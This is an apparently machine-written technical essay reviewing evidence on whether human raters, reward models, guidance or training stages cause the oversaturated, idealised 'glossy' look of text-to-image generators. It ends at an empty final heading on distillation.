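Advertising seems the natural place to look for evidence of behaviour, since advertisers count clicks and pay for them. For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), researchers had some people make ads in human pairs and others with an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then ran the ads online and recorded how they performed. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

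The rated quality of an ad's image had no significant relation to the share of people who clicked or to how long people spent looking. Higher quality was associated with a cost per click about 18 cents lower, or 2.4% of the average, but this result was only marginally significant. If ratings predict so little about what people do with an image, a company that tunes its generator on ratings may be gaining less than it thinks.

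Looks may still matter in advertising, since a non-significant result can hide a small effect and a rating of image quality isn't a rating of gloss. A click is also a quick reaction to one picture, so it has the same weakness as a vote. Someone might click on a glossy ad and be tired of the style a few days later.

People may also dislike a picture because they think a machine made it. In one of the two studies in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants saw two complete advertisements for a fictional phone side by side, one by a person and one by an AI system. They first chose between them, then guessed which was AI-generated. The researchers could compare the choices with the guesses to look for a bias against the ad people believed was machine-made.

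Having people choose before asking them about AI keeps the researchers from planting the idea, but it doesn't show which judgment influenced the other. Some participants might have suspected from the start that an ad was AI-made and rejected it for that reason. Others might have disliked its wording and then guessed "AI" because they associate AI with bad work. Both would produce the same correlation between disliking an ad and thinking it AI-made. The ads also differed in both text and image, so even a clear preference for one ad wouldn't show that people preferred its image.

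Researchers would have to assign labels at random to separate suspicion of AI from dislike of gloss. They could tell half the participants that a photographer took a set of glossy and plain pictures, tell the other half that an AI system made them, and ask everyone how much they like each one. If the label explains the dislike, glossy pictures should get good ratings when credited to a photographer, and the AI label should lower the ratings of plain and glossy pictures equally. If people are tired of gloss itself, glossy pictures should get poor ratings under both labels.

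The answer may have changed since Playground ran its test in 2024. Smooth skin and rich colour used to suggest an expensive photographer. As generated pictures spread, people began to take these traits as signs of AI, sometimes wrongly, as with the retouched clothing model in *MIRAGE*. Someone who dislikes AI images could therefore come to dislike gloss even if their taste in colour hasn't changed. Developers could now be getting complaints about the look people chose in 2024, even if they measured those choices correctly.

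## Whether raters or reward models favour gloss

A more accurate reward model would correct the model's own errors but not the raters' bias, so the remedy for gloss depends on which of the two causes it. The cleanest test would show people and reward models the same pairs of pictures, each pair differing in a single trait, and compare their choices. Nobody seems to have done this for the glossy look as a whole. Researchers have mostly tested people and reward models separately, and the results differ considerably between colour, faces and texture.

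### Turning up the colour in photographs

Fang and colleagues measured how far generated pictures exceed photographs in saturation, and also tested whether reward models favour the excess. They took real photographs, changed only the saturation, and scored the results with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and MPS. All four gave higher scores to unnaturally vivid versions. Since nothing else differed, the saturation must have raised the scores. This is the most direct evidence that reward models favour any of the glossy traits.

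Fang and colleagues write that human ratings often favour vivid pictures too, but this experiment doesn't test that, because no people rated the photographs. People in the 1997 experiment preferred slightly boosted colour, so a reward model whose score peaked a little above the original saturation might be predicting human preferences well, while one whose score was still rising at 150% would probably be wrong. Asking a few dozen people to rate the same photographs would show at what saturation their ratings diverge from the model's scores.

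### Accuracy close to a coin toss

A second test used 189,490 real photographs. For each one, Fang and colleagues had a model write a caption and a generator make six pictures from it, at guidance scales from 7.5 to 30. They assumed that the photograph had the most realistic colour and that each increase in guidance made the colour worse. They trained their own colour-fidelity metric on these rankings, then compared it with the reward models on 5,000 pairs of each kind:

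| Scorer | Chose the picture with less guidance | Chose the photograph over its 7.5 version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 44.3% | 42.7% |
| MPS | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| PickScore | 51.4% | 48.5% |
| HPSv3 | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Colour-fidelity metric | 83.6% | 80.1% |

Fang and colleagues attribute the reward models' low accuracy to a bias toward vivid, high-contrast pictures, but these figures show a weak bias at most. If guidance changed only the colour, a reward model that always chose the more vivid picture would score 0% in the first column, and one unaffected by colour would score 50%. ImageReward and MPS chose the picture with more guidance about 56% of the time. The standard error with 5,000 pairs is about 0.7 percentage points, so this preference is small but not due to chance. HPSv3 more often chose the picture with less guidance. But very strong guidance also damages pictures in ways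 unrelated to colour, so HPSv3 may have penalised the damage more than it rewarded the saturation.

The colour-fidelity metric was trained to reproduce this same ranking, so the comparison unfairly favours it. It could also have identified many of the photographs just by detecting which pictures were generated. Its results do agree with what is known about some of the models. Playground v2.5, which its developers deliberately made vivid, scored relatively badly, and SRPO, which was tuned for realism, scored highest.

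### Realistic colour and likeable colour

In another of the experiments, trained human annotators, three per picture, rated 6,690 generated pictures on sharpness, lighting, saturation and how realistic the colour looked. The colour-fidelity metric's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.85. This somewhat supports the assumption that more guidance means less realistic colour, and suggests that people notice unrealistic colour when asked about it.

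HPSv3's scores also had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, and even ImageReward's had one of 0.63. Reward models could still favour unrealistic colour despite these correlations, because the annotators were judging more than colour and the pictures presumably differed in general quality. A model's scores could match the ratings for most pictures and still be wrong about saturation.

To see how, let $Q$ be a picture's general quality and $V$ its vividness, each with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the other. If the reward model's score is $Q + 0.3V$ and people's rating is $Q - 0.5V$, the correlation between them is

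$$\frac{1 - 0.3 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1+0.3^2)(1+0.5^2)}} \approx 0.73.$$

This is about as high as HPSv3's correlation, even though the reward model gives higher scores for something people mark down. The disagreement may do little harm when the score only ranks finished pictures. It matters much more in tuning, because a generator that cannot easily raise $Q$ can still raise $V$.

Ratings of realism also don't measure enjoyment. Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023), in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, asked 33 students to rate the pleasantness of 400 photographs from −100 to 100. The students saw each photograph once in colour and once in greyscale, about a day apart. Colour raised the average rating of pleasant photographs from 23.2 to 33.3, but slightly lowered that of unpleasant ones, from −40.9 to −42.6. A laboratory repeat gave the same pattern. In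 a third experiment, the effect of halving the saturation also depended on whether the photograph was pleasant.

Lin and colleagues didn't raise saturation above the original level, so their results don't show where people's liking for it peaks. Earlier research, reviewed in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, suggests that it does peak, because Western adults prefer more saturated colours only if they aren't "too vivid". Lin and colleagues add that the effect of colour depends on the subject, so a reward model that gives images of a beach and a street fight the same bonus for saturation probably scores the fight incorrectly.

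### Less colour at no cost to the prompt

Raters might put up with extra colour if it came with pictures that fitted their prompts better, as stronger guidance often provides. Fang and colleagues' correction for oversaturation suggests that much of the extra colour isn't needed for this. It lowers guidance only in the parts of a picture where their metric suggests that the colour looks wrong. The guidance scale at position $(u,v)$ and step $t$ of $T$ is

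$$s_t(u,v) = s_0\left[1 - \lambda\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)a(u,v)\right],$$

where $s_0$ is the normal scale, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $a(u,v)$ runs from 0 (no sign of a problem) to 1 (the strongest sign). With $s_0 = 7$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, guidance in the worst areas starts at 2.8, reaches 4.9 halfway through and returns to 7 at the end. Elsewhere it stays close to 7 throughout.

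The correction roughly halved the gap in saturation between Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures and real photographs. It cut Hunyuan-DiT's gap from 0.14 to 0.03 and PixArt-Σ's from 0.09 to 0.02. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, didn't fall for any of the three models, so the correction removed roughly half or more of the excess saturation without measurably worsening the match.

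When Fang and colleagues used HPSv3 to find the problem areas, Stable Diffusion 3.5's gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.11. With their own metric, it shrank to 0.07. HPSv3's network therefore seems to contain some information about where colour looks wrong, even though its overall score rises with saturation.

### Reward models that pull in opposite directions

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found that tuning against a reward model doesn't always make pictures more vivid. It should if reward models simply passed on a shared human taste for vivid colour. They worked on inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture they generated 16 fillings, had a reward model pick the best and the worst, and trained the inpainting model on that pair. They repeated this with nine reward models.

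HPSv2 favoured bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore tended to favour the opposite. Both reward models build on CLIP and learned from human choices. Either their raters had different tastes or at least one of the networks learned something its raters didn't intend. In both cases, some of the push toward vivid colour comes from a particular reward model and its data rather than from people in general.

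This doesn't fit easily with the saturation test, in which PickScore gave higher scores to more vivid photographs. Both results could be right if PickScore rewards saturation when everything else is equal but also rewards simple compositions, which tend to have muted colours. Shen and colleagues describe tendencies of whole pictures, so they can't separate the two effects.

Which reward model worked better depended on the starting model. BrushNet already produced vibrant fillings, and it improved more with PickScore. On one benchmark judged by GPT-4, training on PickScore's choices raised its score from 79.4 to 82.7, while training on HPSv2's raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer pictures and did slightly better with HPSv2, rising from 83.9 to 84.7, compared with 84.2 for PickScore. Averaging the rankings of all nine scorers came close to the best result for both models. Averaging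 can cancel biases specific to individual reward models, but it won't remove a bias they all share.

### Attractive faces

The evidence about raters is better for faces than for colour. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett analysed responses from 47 people who ranked faces in sets of four. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards they rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was.

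The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so differences in generation quality couldn't affect the ranking. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This held under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006), as expected. It also held under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018), which clearly shows rater bias, since attractiveness should have been irrelevant there.

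Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they might have rated the face they put first as more attractive to be consistent. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or make-up, which could affect both the rankings and the ratings.

The aesthetic wording produced a larger bias than the fidelity wording (p = 0.028). To see what this would mean for a public leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 tournaments between unattractive real faces and attractive generated ones. They rated both sides with Elo, a system borrowed from chess in which a lead of $D$ points corresponds to a winning chance of

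$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics reduced the lead only slightly, from 131 points (68%) to 117 (66%).

In the reverse contest, attractive real faces led less attractive generated ones by only about 12 points, a 52% win rate, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The real faces had an average attractiveness rating of 63.5 and the generated ones 53.7, compared with 34.1 and 67.9 in the first contest. Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to show how large the effect could be, and real leaderboards include many prompts without faces, so the 124 points aren't an estimate of the error in any actual ranking.

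### How reward models score a face

Mannering and colleagues next edited 100 celebrity faces, changing one of 40 labelled attributes at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score. Making a face more attractive had the strongest correlation of any attribute for four of the five reward models:

| Reward model | Correlation between score and attractiveness edit |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
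| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest attributes for plain CLIP or LAION's aesthetic predictor. Several of the reward models build on CLIP, so their preference for attractiveness probably came from the human choices they were trained on.

An edit meant to make a face more attractive can also remove flaws or change the lighting, and the correlation might reflect those changes. HPSv3 also gave higher scores to more attractive faces in two collections of unedited photographs. The correlation was a modest 0.35 in each, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. On faces from five generators, scored with the prompts that produced them, the correlations for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 ranged from 0.07 to 0.35.

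ImageReward's weaker bias may come from how its developers collected their data. According to *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated each picture's fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before they ranked the pictures by preference. PickScore's data came from people told to click on the picture they personally preferred. When Mannering and colleagues gave ImageReward a detailed caption for each face, it no longer scored attractive faces higher. But ImageReward also builds on a different network from the others, so the annotators' instructions may not explain its weaker bias.

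### An unattractive face, made attractive

To test whether these correlations affect what a generator produces, Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 and a small face generator against PickScore. They used a separate network, trained on human ratings of attractiveness, to score 5,000 faces from each model after each of three rounds of training. Predicted attractiveness trended upward for both models, and the faces became younger and more female. Drawing errors also became less common, so part of the rise may reflect better-drawn faces.

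The next experiment makes that explanation less likely. It used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to get a higher score without changing the generator, on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of raising the HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

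HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward fit to the prompt as well as beauty, but here the generator raised the score by ignoring the prompt. No one asked people which of these faces they would choose, but someone who wanted an unattractive face would presumably not choose one scoring 0.87. The reward model therefore seems to have applied a real human bias where people wouldn't.

Once developers know about a bias like this, they can correct for much of it. Mannering and colleagues added a term to each score that depended only on predicted attractiveness. They fitted the term to make the scores nearly independent of predicted attractiveness while changing them as little as possible. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5's faces, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction doesn't reduce the bias in the raters' choices, and it needs a separate predictor for every trait.

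### Grain, blur and *The Scream*

Guo and colleagues tested how reward models judge pictures that are meant to be unattractive. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or gloom. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, and the reward models had to pick which better fitted the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human evaluators.

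| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (not trained on preferences) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (not trained on preferences) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 scored the conventional picture higher more than half the time, even though the prompt described the other one. The prompts weren't too hard to understand, since BLIP and CLIP, which only match pictures with text, both did well.

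HPSv3 is a newer and much larger network than HPSv2.1, and it was trained on pairs that almost all raters agreed on. If a weak network or noisy data caused the bias toward polish, HPSv3 should have done better than HPSv2.1. It did worse, which suggests that the bias comes from the raters, or from the developers' decision to discard pairs on which raters disagreed.

The same pattern appeared in real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs from a photography site, all of which used motion blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the full prompt, including the style, and gave the clean one 5.90 points more on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs imitating worn or faulty film and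 about 8 for deliberate blur.

HPSv3 scored Fang and colleagues' photographs above generated versions 58% of the time, so it doesn't penalise photographs in general. Those photographs had passed a quality filter, and HPSv3 seems to penalise roughness instead.

HPSv3 also gives low scores to paintings. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on its August 2025 leaderboard, below most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished generated pictures can score between 10 and 15. This is a good reason not to use HPSv3 as a measure of artistic value, but it doesn't show that HPSv3 mispredicts its raters' preferences. Many people might choose a polished generated picture over a Munch if they saw both for a few seconds without labels.

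Guo and colleagues tested facial expressions, which is closer to the example of the tired office worker. They generated happy pictures and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for BLIP were 96%, 79% and 95%. Tuning a generator against HPSv3 would therefore strongly favour making the worker look happier.

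### What a generator learns from each reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator with different rewards and compared what it learned. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. One reward, HPS, predicts human preference. Two others measure correctness. GDino uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

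Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours that often became oversaturated. GDino and ORM produced simpler scenes built around a central object. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier gains, but the colours remained unrealistic. Every reward also led to malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

This evidence is useful because the reward changed while the generator and the training prompts stayed the same. It also supports Krea's complaint that chasing correctness benchmarks can harm a picture's appearance, though the harm here is dull composition, not smooth skin. The evidence is weaker because Hong and colleagues identified the colours and compositions by eye, without measuring saturation or the subject's position.

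GPT-4o also scored the pictures for realism and aesthetics. Training the larger Janus-Pro model on HPS raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 and lowered its realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, as one would expect if the pictures were getting glossier. But the smaller model started out much worse, and training on HPS raised both its scores. Apparently a weak generator has real faults to fix before gloss becomes the easiest way to earn more reward.

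Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people had identified as flawed and one they had identified as free of flaws. HPS gave the flawless picture a higher score in 108 pairs, LAION's aesthetic predictor in 84 and ImageReward in 133. This is clearly reward-model error, because people can see the flaws and the scores largely don't reflect them. But the flaws are drawing errors, which are separate from gloss.

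To fix this, they used about 200 examples to build an extra reward for pictures without visible faults. When they added it to HPS, the larger model's realism rose to 0.66 and its aesthetic score fell back to 0.58. They attribute the lower aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour. If they're right, GPT-4o's earlier aesthetic score was higher partly because the pictures were oversaturated.

### Which traits come from raters

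The evidence suggests that the preference for idealised faces comes mainly from the raters. People ranked attractive faces higher even when asked about fidelity, and reward models trained on human choices do the same. The reward models add an error of their own when they score attractive or happy faces higher even though the prompt asks for an unattractive or unhappy one.

The preference for strong colour probably comes from both raters and reward models. People like somewhat more colour than looks natural, at least in pleasant scenes, so an accurate reward model should reward a little extra. The disagreement between HPSv2 and PickScore, and the oversaturated pictures that came from training on HPS, suggest that some reward models favour much more colour than people do. No one has asked people to rate the photographs in the saturation test, so the size of the difference is unknown.

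It is harder to tell whether raters or reward models favour smooth texture. HPSv3 gives low scores to grain and deliberate blur, which suggests that it favours clean pictures, but a clean photograph can still have visible pores. HPSv2 favours rich detail, which should count against waxy skin. In Fang and colleagues' test, four older measures of image quality, which mainly detect damage in photographs, scored the generated picture higher than the real one at least 76% of the time. This may be because a smooth surface has little texture that could be mistaken for damage. None of these studies asked people to choose between smooth skin and skin with pores.

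The centred subject has the least to do with taste. It appeared when the model was rewarded for drawing the right objects, and a large object in the middle of the frame is presumably easy for a detector to find.

There is almost no evidence on whether raters or reward models favour blurred backgrounds. Batifol and colleagues say from experience that raters do, while a reward model that values rich detail might prefer the opposite. This would be easy to test, since software can blur the background of an existing photograph without changing anything else.

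## At which stage of training the look appears

If a generator already made oversaturated pictures before preference tuning, the oversaturation didn't originate with raters or reward models, even if raters prefer it and reward models score it highly. To find out, researchers would have to examine successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, but developers seldom release them.

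### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the effect of one training stage, researchers need the checkpoints from just before and just after it. They should run both with the same prompts, starting noise, number of sampling steps and guidance scale, and turn off any prompt rewriting.

Stronger guidance adds saturation by itself, so someone who ran the earlier checkpoint at a guidance scale of 5 and the later one at 10 could mistakenly attribute the whole increase in saturation to training.

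Sharing the starting noise helps because two checkpoints of one model often turn it into similar pictures. Suppose saturation varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a training stage raises it by 0.02. With 100 unrelated pictures from each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, so the increase could easily be chance. If pictures made from the same noise have saturations that correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to

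$$0.10\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.8)}{100}} \approx 0.006,$$

and the same increase stands out clearly.

Comparing checkpoints can mislead even when they use the same guidance scale. Lee and colleagues ran Krea 2's reinforcement learning without guidance, and the model's unguided pictures quickly became much more like guided ones. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the gap between guided and unguided pictures narrowed during reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. If researchers compared checkpoints from before and after such training with guidance off, the training would appear to add effects that users were already getting from guidance. It's safer to compare them at several guidance scales.

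Most public comparisons control for little of this. Fast Company's *Welcome to the age of the underdog AI model* describes a demonstration in which Krea and Google's Nano Banana both drew "a cat riding a bicycle". Krea's cats were varied, while Google's all looked like pages from a colouring book. But the products differ in training data and tuning, and possibly in how they rewrite prompts, so we can't tell from the demonstration what made Google's cats alike. Krea's two hosted models, Krea 2 Medium and Krea 2 Large, are a closer match, but they differ in size as well as in post-training.

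Any difference in look between the open-weight versions, Krea 2 Raw and Krea 2 Turbo, could come from supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, distillation or the sampling settings. In its code repository, Krea describes Raw as a base model without post-training or distillation. It recommends running Raw for 52 steps with guidance at 3.5, and Turbo for 8 steps with guidance off. The example commands also use different resolutions (1,024 and 2,048 pixels a side), which could change how much skin texture is visible.

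### Krea 2 was oversaturated before preference tuning

The report on Krea 2, published in June 2026, gives more detail about individual training stages than any outside comparison could. Lee and colleagues report that "high-saturation and texture issues" were prevalent in the checkpoints before supervised fine-tuning, which itself came before preference tuning. They found that fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked images was particularly helpful in addressing these issues. This contradicts the idea that a natural-looking base model turns glossy when developers tune it on preferences.

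This also weakens two versions of the training-data explanation. Krea had filtered AI-generated images out of the pretraining data and hadn't selected strictly for beauty, so unless the filter missed a lot, neither AI-generated images nor selection for beauty is a likely source of the saturation.

The look could have come from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For this stage, Lee and colleagues chose whole sources of images known for high quality and a good range of styles. If these sources favour vivid pictures, the model would have learned to produce them. They don't say whether the look was already present before midtraining.

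The excess colour could also have come from the guidance used in sampling rather than from anything the model had learned. Lee and colleagues don't give the guidance scale they used to inspect the early checkpoints, but they probably used some guidance, because base models usually make poor pictures without it. If they also lowered guidance as the checkpoints improved, the change attributed to supervised fine-tuning may have come from the lower guidance.

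The report gives no saturation figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. "Texture issues" could mean waxy surfaces or rough, noisy ones.

Krea's model card places Raw before post-training and fine-tuning, and in passing seems to call it "midtrain", so Raw is probably one of the checkpoints that had these problems, or close to one. Anyone with a large enough graphics card could use it to test the guidance explanation by generating pictures from the same thousand prompts with guidance off and then at several increasing settings. If the unguided pictures are already more saturated than comparable photographs, guidance isn't the whole explanation.

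Image generators can get colour wrong even without preference tuning. *CoDA* finds colour statistics unlike those of photographs in images from BigGAN and ProGAN, two generators that predate preference tuning of image models, and from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The difference persisted in 2,000 closely matched pairs of real and generated images per generator, so subject matter doesn't explain it. But the generated palettes were often muted, which isn't what people complain about in glossy pictures.

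Pretraining data can also give a model a stylistic habit directly. While pretraining Krea 2, the team noticed that the model tended to draw flat-coloured backgrounds and borders. They filtered out the images responsible, using measures such as colour variety and the share of pure black or white pixels.

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model's output more like the pictures chosen for training, so it doesn't always reduce gloss. Meta's team chose Emu's pictures partly for vibrant colour, whereas Krea's were presumably less saturated than its model's output at the time.

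### What preference optimization added

Krea next tuned the model on pairs of images in two rounds. The first used many synthetic pairs, most of which included at least one image from the model being trained. The second used only choices made by Krea's own human annotators, as with FLUX.1 Krea.

This stage caused a problem that Lee and colleagues call policy divergence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) tries to increase the margin

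$$m = \log\frac{p(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \log\frac{p(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)},$$

where $x_w$ is the chosen image, $x_l$ is the rejected one, $p$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. Suppose training makes the chosen image twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The margin is then $\log 4$. But it is also $\log 4$ if the chosen image becomes a quarter as likely and the rejected one a sixteenth as likely. The objective treats these two results as equally good, although in the second the model has moved away from both images and must be producing something else instead. With enough pairs to cover everything the model could draw, the comparisons would settle what that something is. Real datasets cover only a tiny part.

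Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 lowered the probability of both images in a preference pair with every mixture of preference data they tried. The model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and late in training its pictures developed high-frequency artifacts (unwanted fine patterns). The team added a term to the training objective to limit the drift.

Preference tuning caused this damage, but it differs from the glossy look because waxy skin has too little fine detail, while these pictures had spurious fine detail. Lee and colleagues don't report that this stage raised saturation or blurred backgrounds, though they may not have measured either. Their annotators were also working for a company that sells an alternative to the glossy look, so another company's annotators might have pushed the model toward that look.

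The reinforcement learning that followed used four rewards, for aesthetics, prompt-following, lettering and absence of structural errors. The aesthetic reward model learned from the previous stage's preference data. The report attributes extra fingers and distorted text to badly chosen rewards, and again doesn't discuss colour.

### A house style from the prompt rewriter

The report's clearest example of narrowing involves Krea's prompt rewriter, which Krea calls the prompt expander. Krea first trained it to imitate detailed captions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the quality of the pictures generated from its captions.

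Lee and colleagues also rewarded variety to keep the expander from converging on a single style. A separate vision network compared the pictures made from different expansions of a prompt, and the expander received a higher reward when the pictures differed. The team tried to phase this reward out during training, but the pictures quickly became similar once its weight was too small, so the team kept it throughout.

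A product can therefore develop a uniform style even if its image model can produce many. Outsiders can test this stage fairly easily, because the reseller fal (2026) offers Krea 2 with a creativity setting. At the "raw" level, the product draws only what the prompt describes, without expanding the prompt. Fixing the seed and changing only this setting would show how much of the lighting, blur and colour comes from the added words.

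### Diffusion-DPO and its successors

According to *ColorFLUX* (2026), Diffusion-DPO, introduced in 2023, was the first method to apply DPO to text-to-image models. It trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. Diffusion models don't directly give the probability of a picture, so the method relies on how accurately the model removes noise from the picture.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are available in both original and tuned versions, so they allow a fair comparison. Researchers have mostly used them to compare overall quality. For example, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a human evaluation of SDXL with and without DPO, in which raters judged content, realism, aesthetic quality and overall preference. A win on these criteria wouldn't show whether the raters liked stronger colour, a softer background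 or a better-drawn hand.

The few remarks about appearance don't describe a glossier model. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO improves prompt-following but that its images have "deficiencies in color and detail". That paper promotes a rival method, though, and the phrase could mean that the colours were too weak or too strong.

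*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without DPO more systematically. It breaks images into concepts and measures how closely the concepts in generated images match those in natural ones. The DPO version matched them more closely and more consistently, so preference tuning doesn't necessarily make generated images less like real ones in every respect. But these concepts mostly describe what a picture contains, so the comparison may miss changes in how it looks, such as waxy skin on a face.

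### Reinforcement learning on one base model

Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for flow models, generates a group of pictures for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its developers released several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so other researchers can compare each one with the base model.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with a version tuned against PickScore, using the same prompts and starting noise. The tuned version kept only 55% of the base model's "color energy" and about half its variety among pictures for the same prompt. A version tuned without the KL penalty, which limits drift from the base model, kept only 38% of the color energy.

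If colour energy tracks saturation, tuning against PickScore made the pictures less colourful. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that PickScore tended to favour muted pictures, but it's hard to reconcile with the saturation test, in which PickScore scored more vivid photographs higher. In any case, a reward learned from human preferences can greatly change a model's colours without making them more vivid.

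The last part of the increase in reward also seems to have come with a disproportionate loss of colour energy. Training raised PickScore by 1.56 points with the penalty and by 1.69 without it. Removing the penalty made the gain less than 10% larger, while colour energy fell by almost another third.

Meral and colleagues also recovered 91% of the tuning's PickScore gain without changing the base model's weights. They added 188 vectors, the same for every prompt, to the activations in its layers. Turning up guidance produced less than 30% of the gain from the vectors, so this kind of tuning isn't equivalent to stronger guidance.

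A constant push need not produce a constant style. Similar vectors recovered 94% of the gain of a version tuned to spell requested words, even though those words differ from one prompt to the next, so the base model evidently turns the same push into different visible changes. The result is better evidence that tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already had, as Dai and colleagues believed of their fine-tuning at Meta.

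McAllister and colleagues varied guidance as well as the reward. Before tuning, guidance greatly improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's quality and prompt-following but gave its pictures "a distinctive low-detail look". After tuning without guidance, the pictures had more detail, while versions tuned with guidance made simpler pictures with what the researchers call "the characteristic, high-contrast look". This links strong contrast and missing detail, two typical glossy traits, more closely to guidance than to the reward. However, the researchers judged this by looking at example pictures, and they repeated the tuning for each guidance scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing guidance after tuning.

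The effect on colour may depend on the reward. Tuning against PickScore lowered colour energy in Meral and colleagues' measurements, whereas Hong and colleagues saw oversaturated pictures after training Janus-Pro on HPS. But the generators also differed, and the effect may reverse during training. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to train copies of one model on different rewards and measure saturation at every checkpoint.

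Some changes of style may not reflect anyone's preference. McAllister and colleagues note that Flow-GRPO's updates are very noisy, and traits that the reward ignores can drift at random. They saw a clear drift in style with every prompt they tried, and less of it with their own method, which compares two pictures generated from the same noise and pushes the model toward the better one. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds should end in different styles if drift is the cause, and in the same style if the reward is.

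### Loss of variety without raters

The most consistent effect of reinforcement learning is a loss of variety. All three rewards that McAllister and colleagues tested reduced variety. PickScore did so fastest, and a vision-language model's check of how well images fit the prompt did so slowest.

Rewards for correctness also reduce variety, even though they don't depend on human taste. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) uses a vision network to measure how much the pictures for one prompt differ from each other. Tuning with Flow-GRPO lowered the average distance from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct pictures alone, the distance fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so at most part of the drop can come from the harmless removal of failed pictures, which fail in many different ways.

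*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different pictures a set contains. Eight identical pictures would score 1, and eight completely different ones would score 8. Eight correct pictures from the base model scored 2.61, and eight from the tuned model scored 2.19.

The standard theory doesn't predict this loss. At the optimum of the usual training goal, tuning multiplies each picture's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is 1 for a correct picture and 0 for an incorrect one, any two correct pictures $x$ and $y$ get the same multiplier, so

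$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Training should make wrong pictures rarer while leaving correct ones as varied as before. In practice, it evidently narrows the output more than this goal requires. One reason could be the noisy drift that McAllister and colleagues describe. Another is that real rewards often give partial credit, which favours pictures that are easy to recognise as correct.

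Language-model researchers have measured variety after each stage, and image developers could do the same. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two families of models that went through the same three kinds of post-training stage, and finds that they lost variety at different stages. Measuring Krea 2 after every stage might therefore not show where OpenAI's or Google's models lost theirs.

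### Distillation can raise or lower saturation

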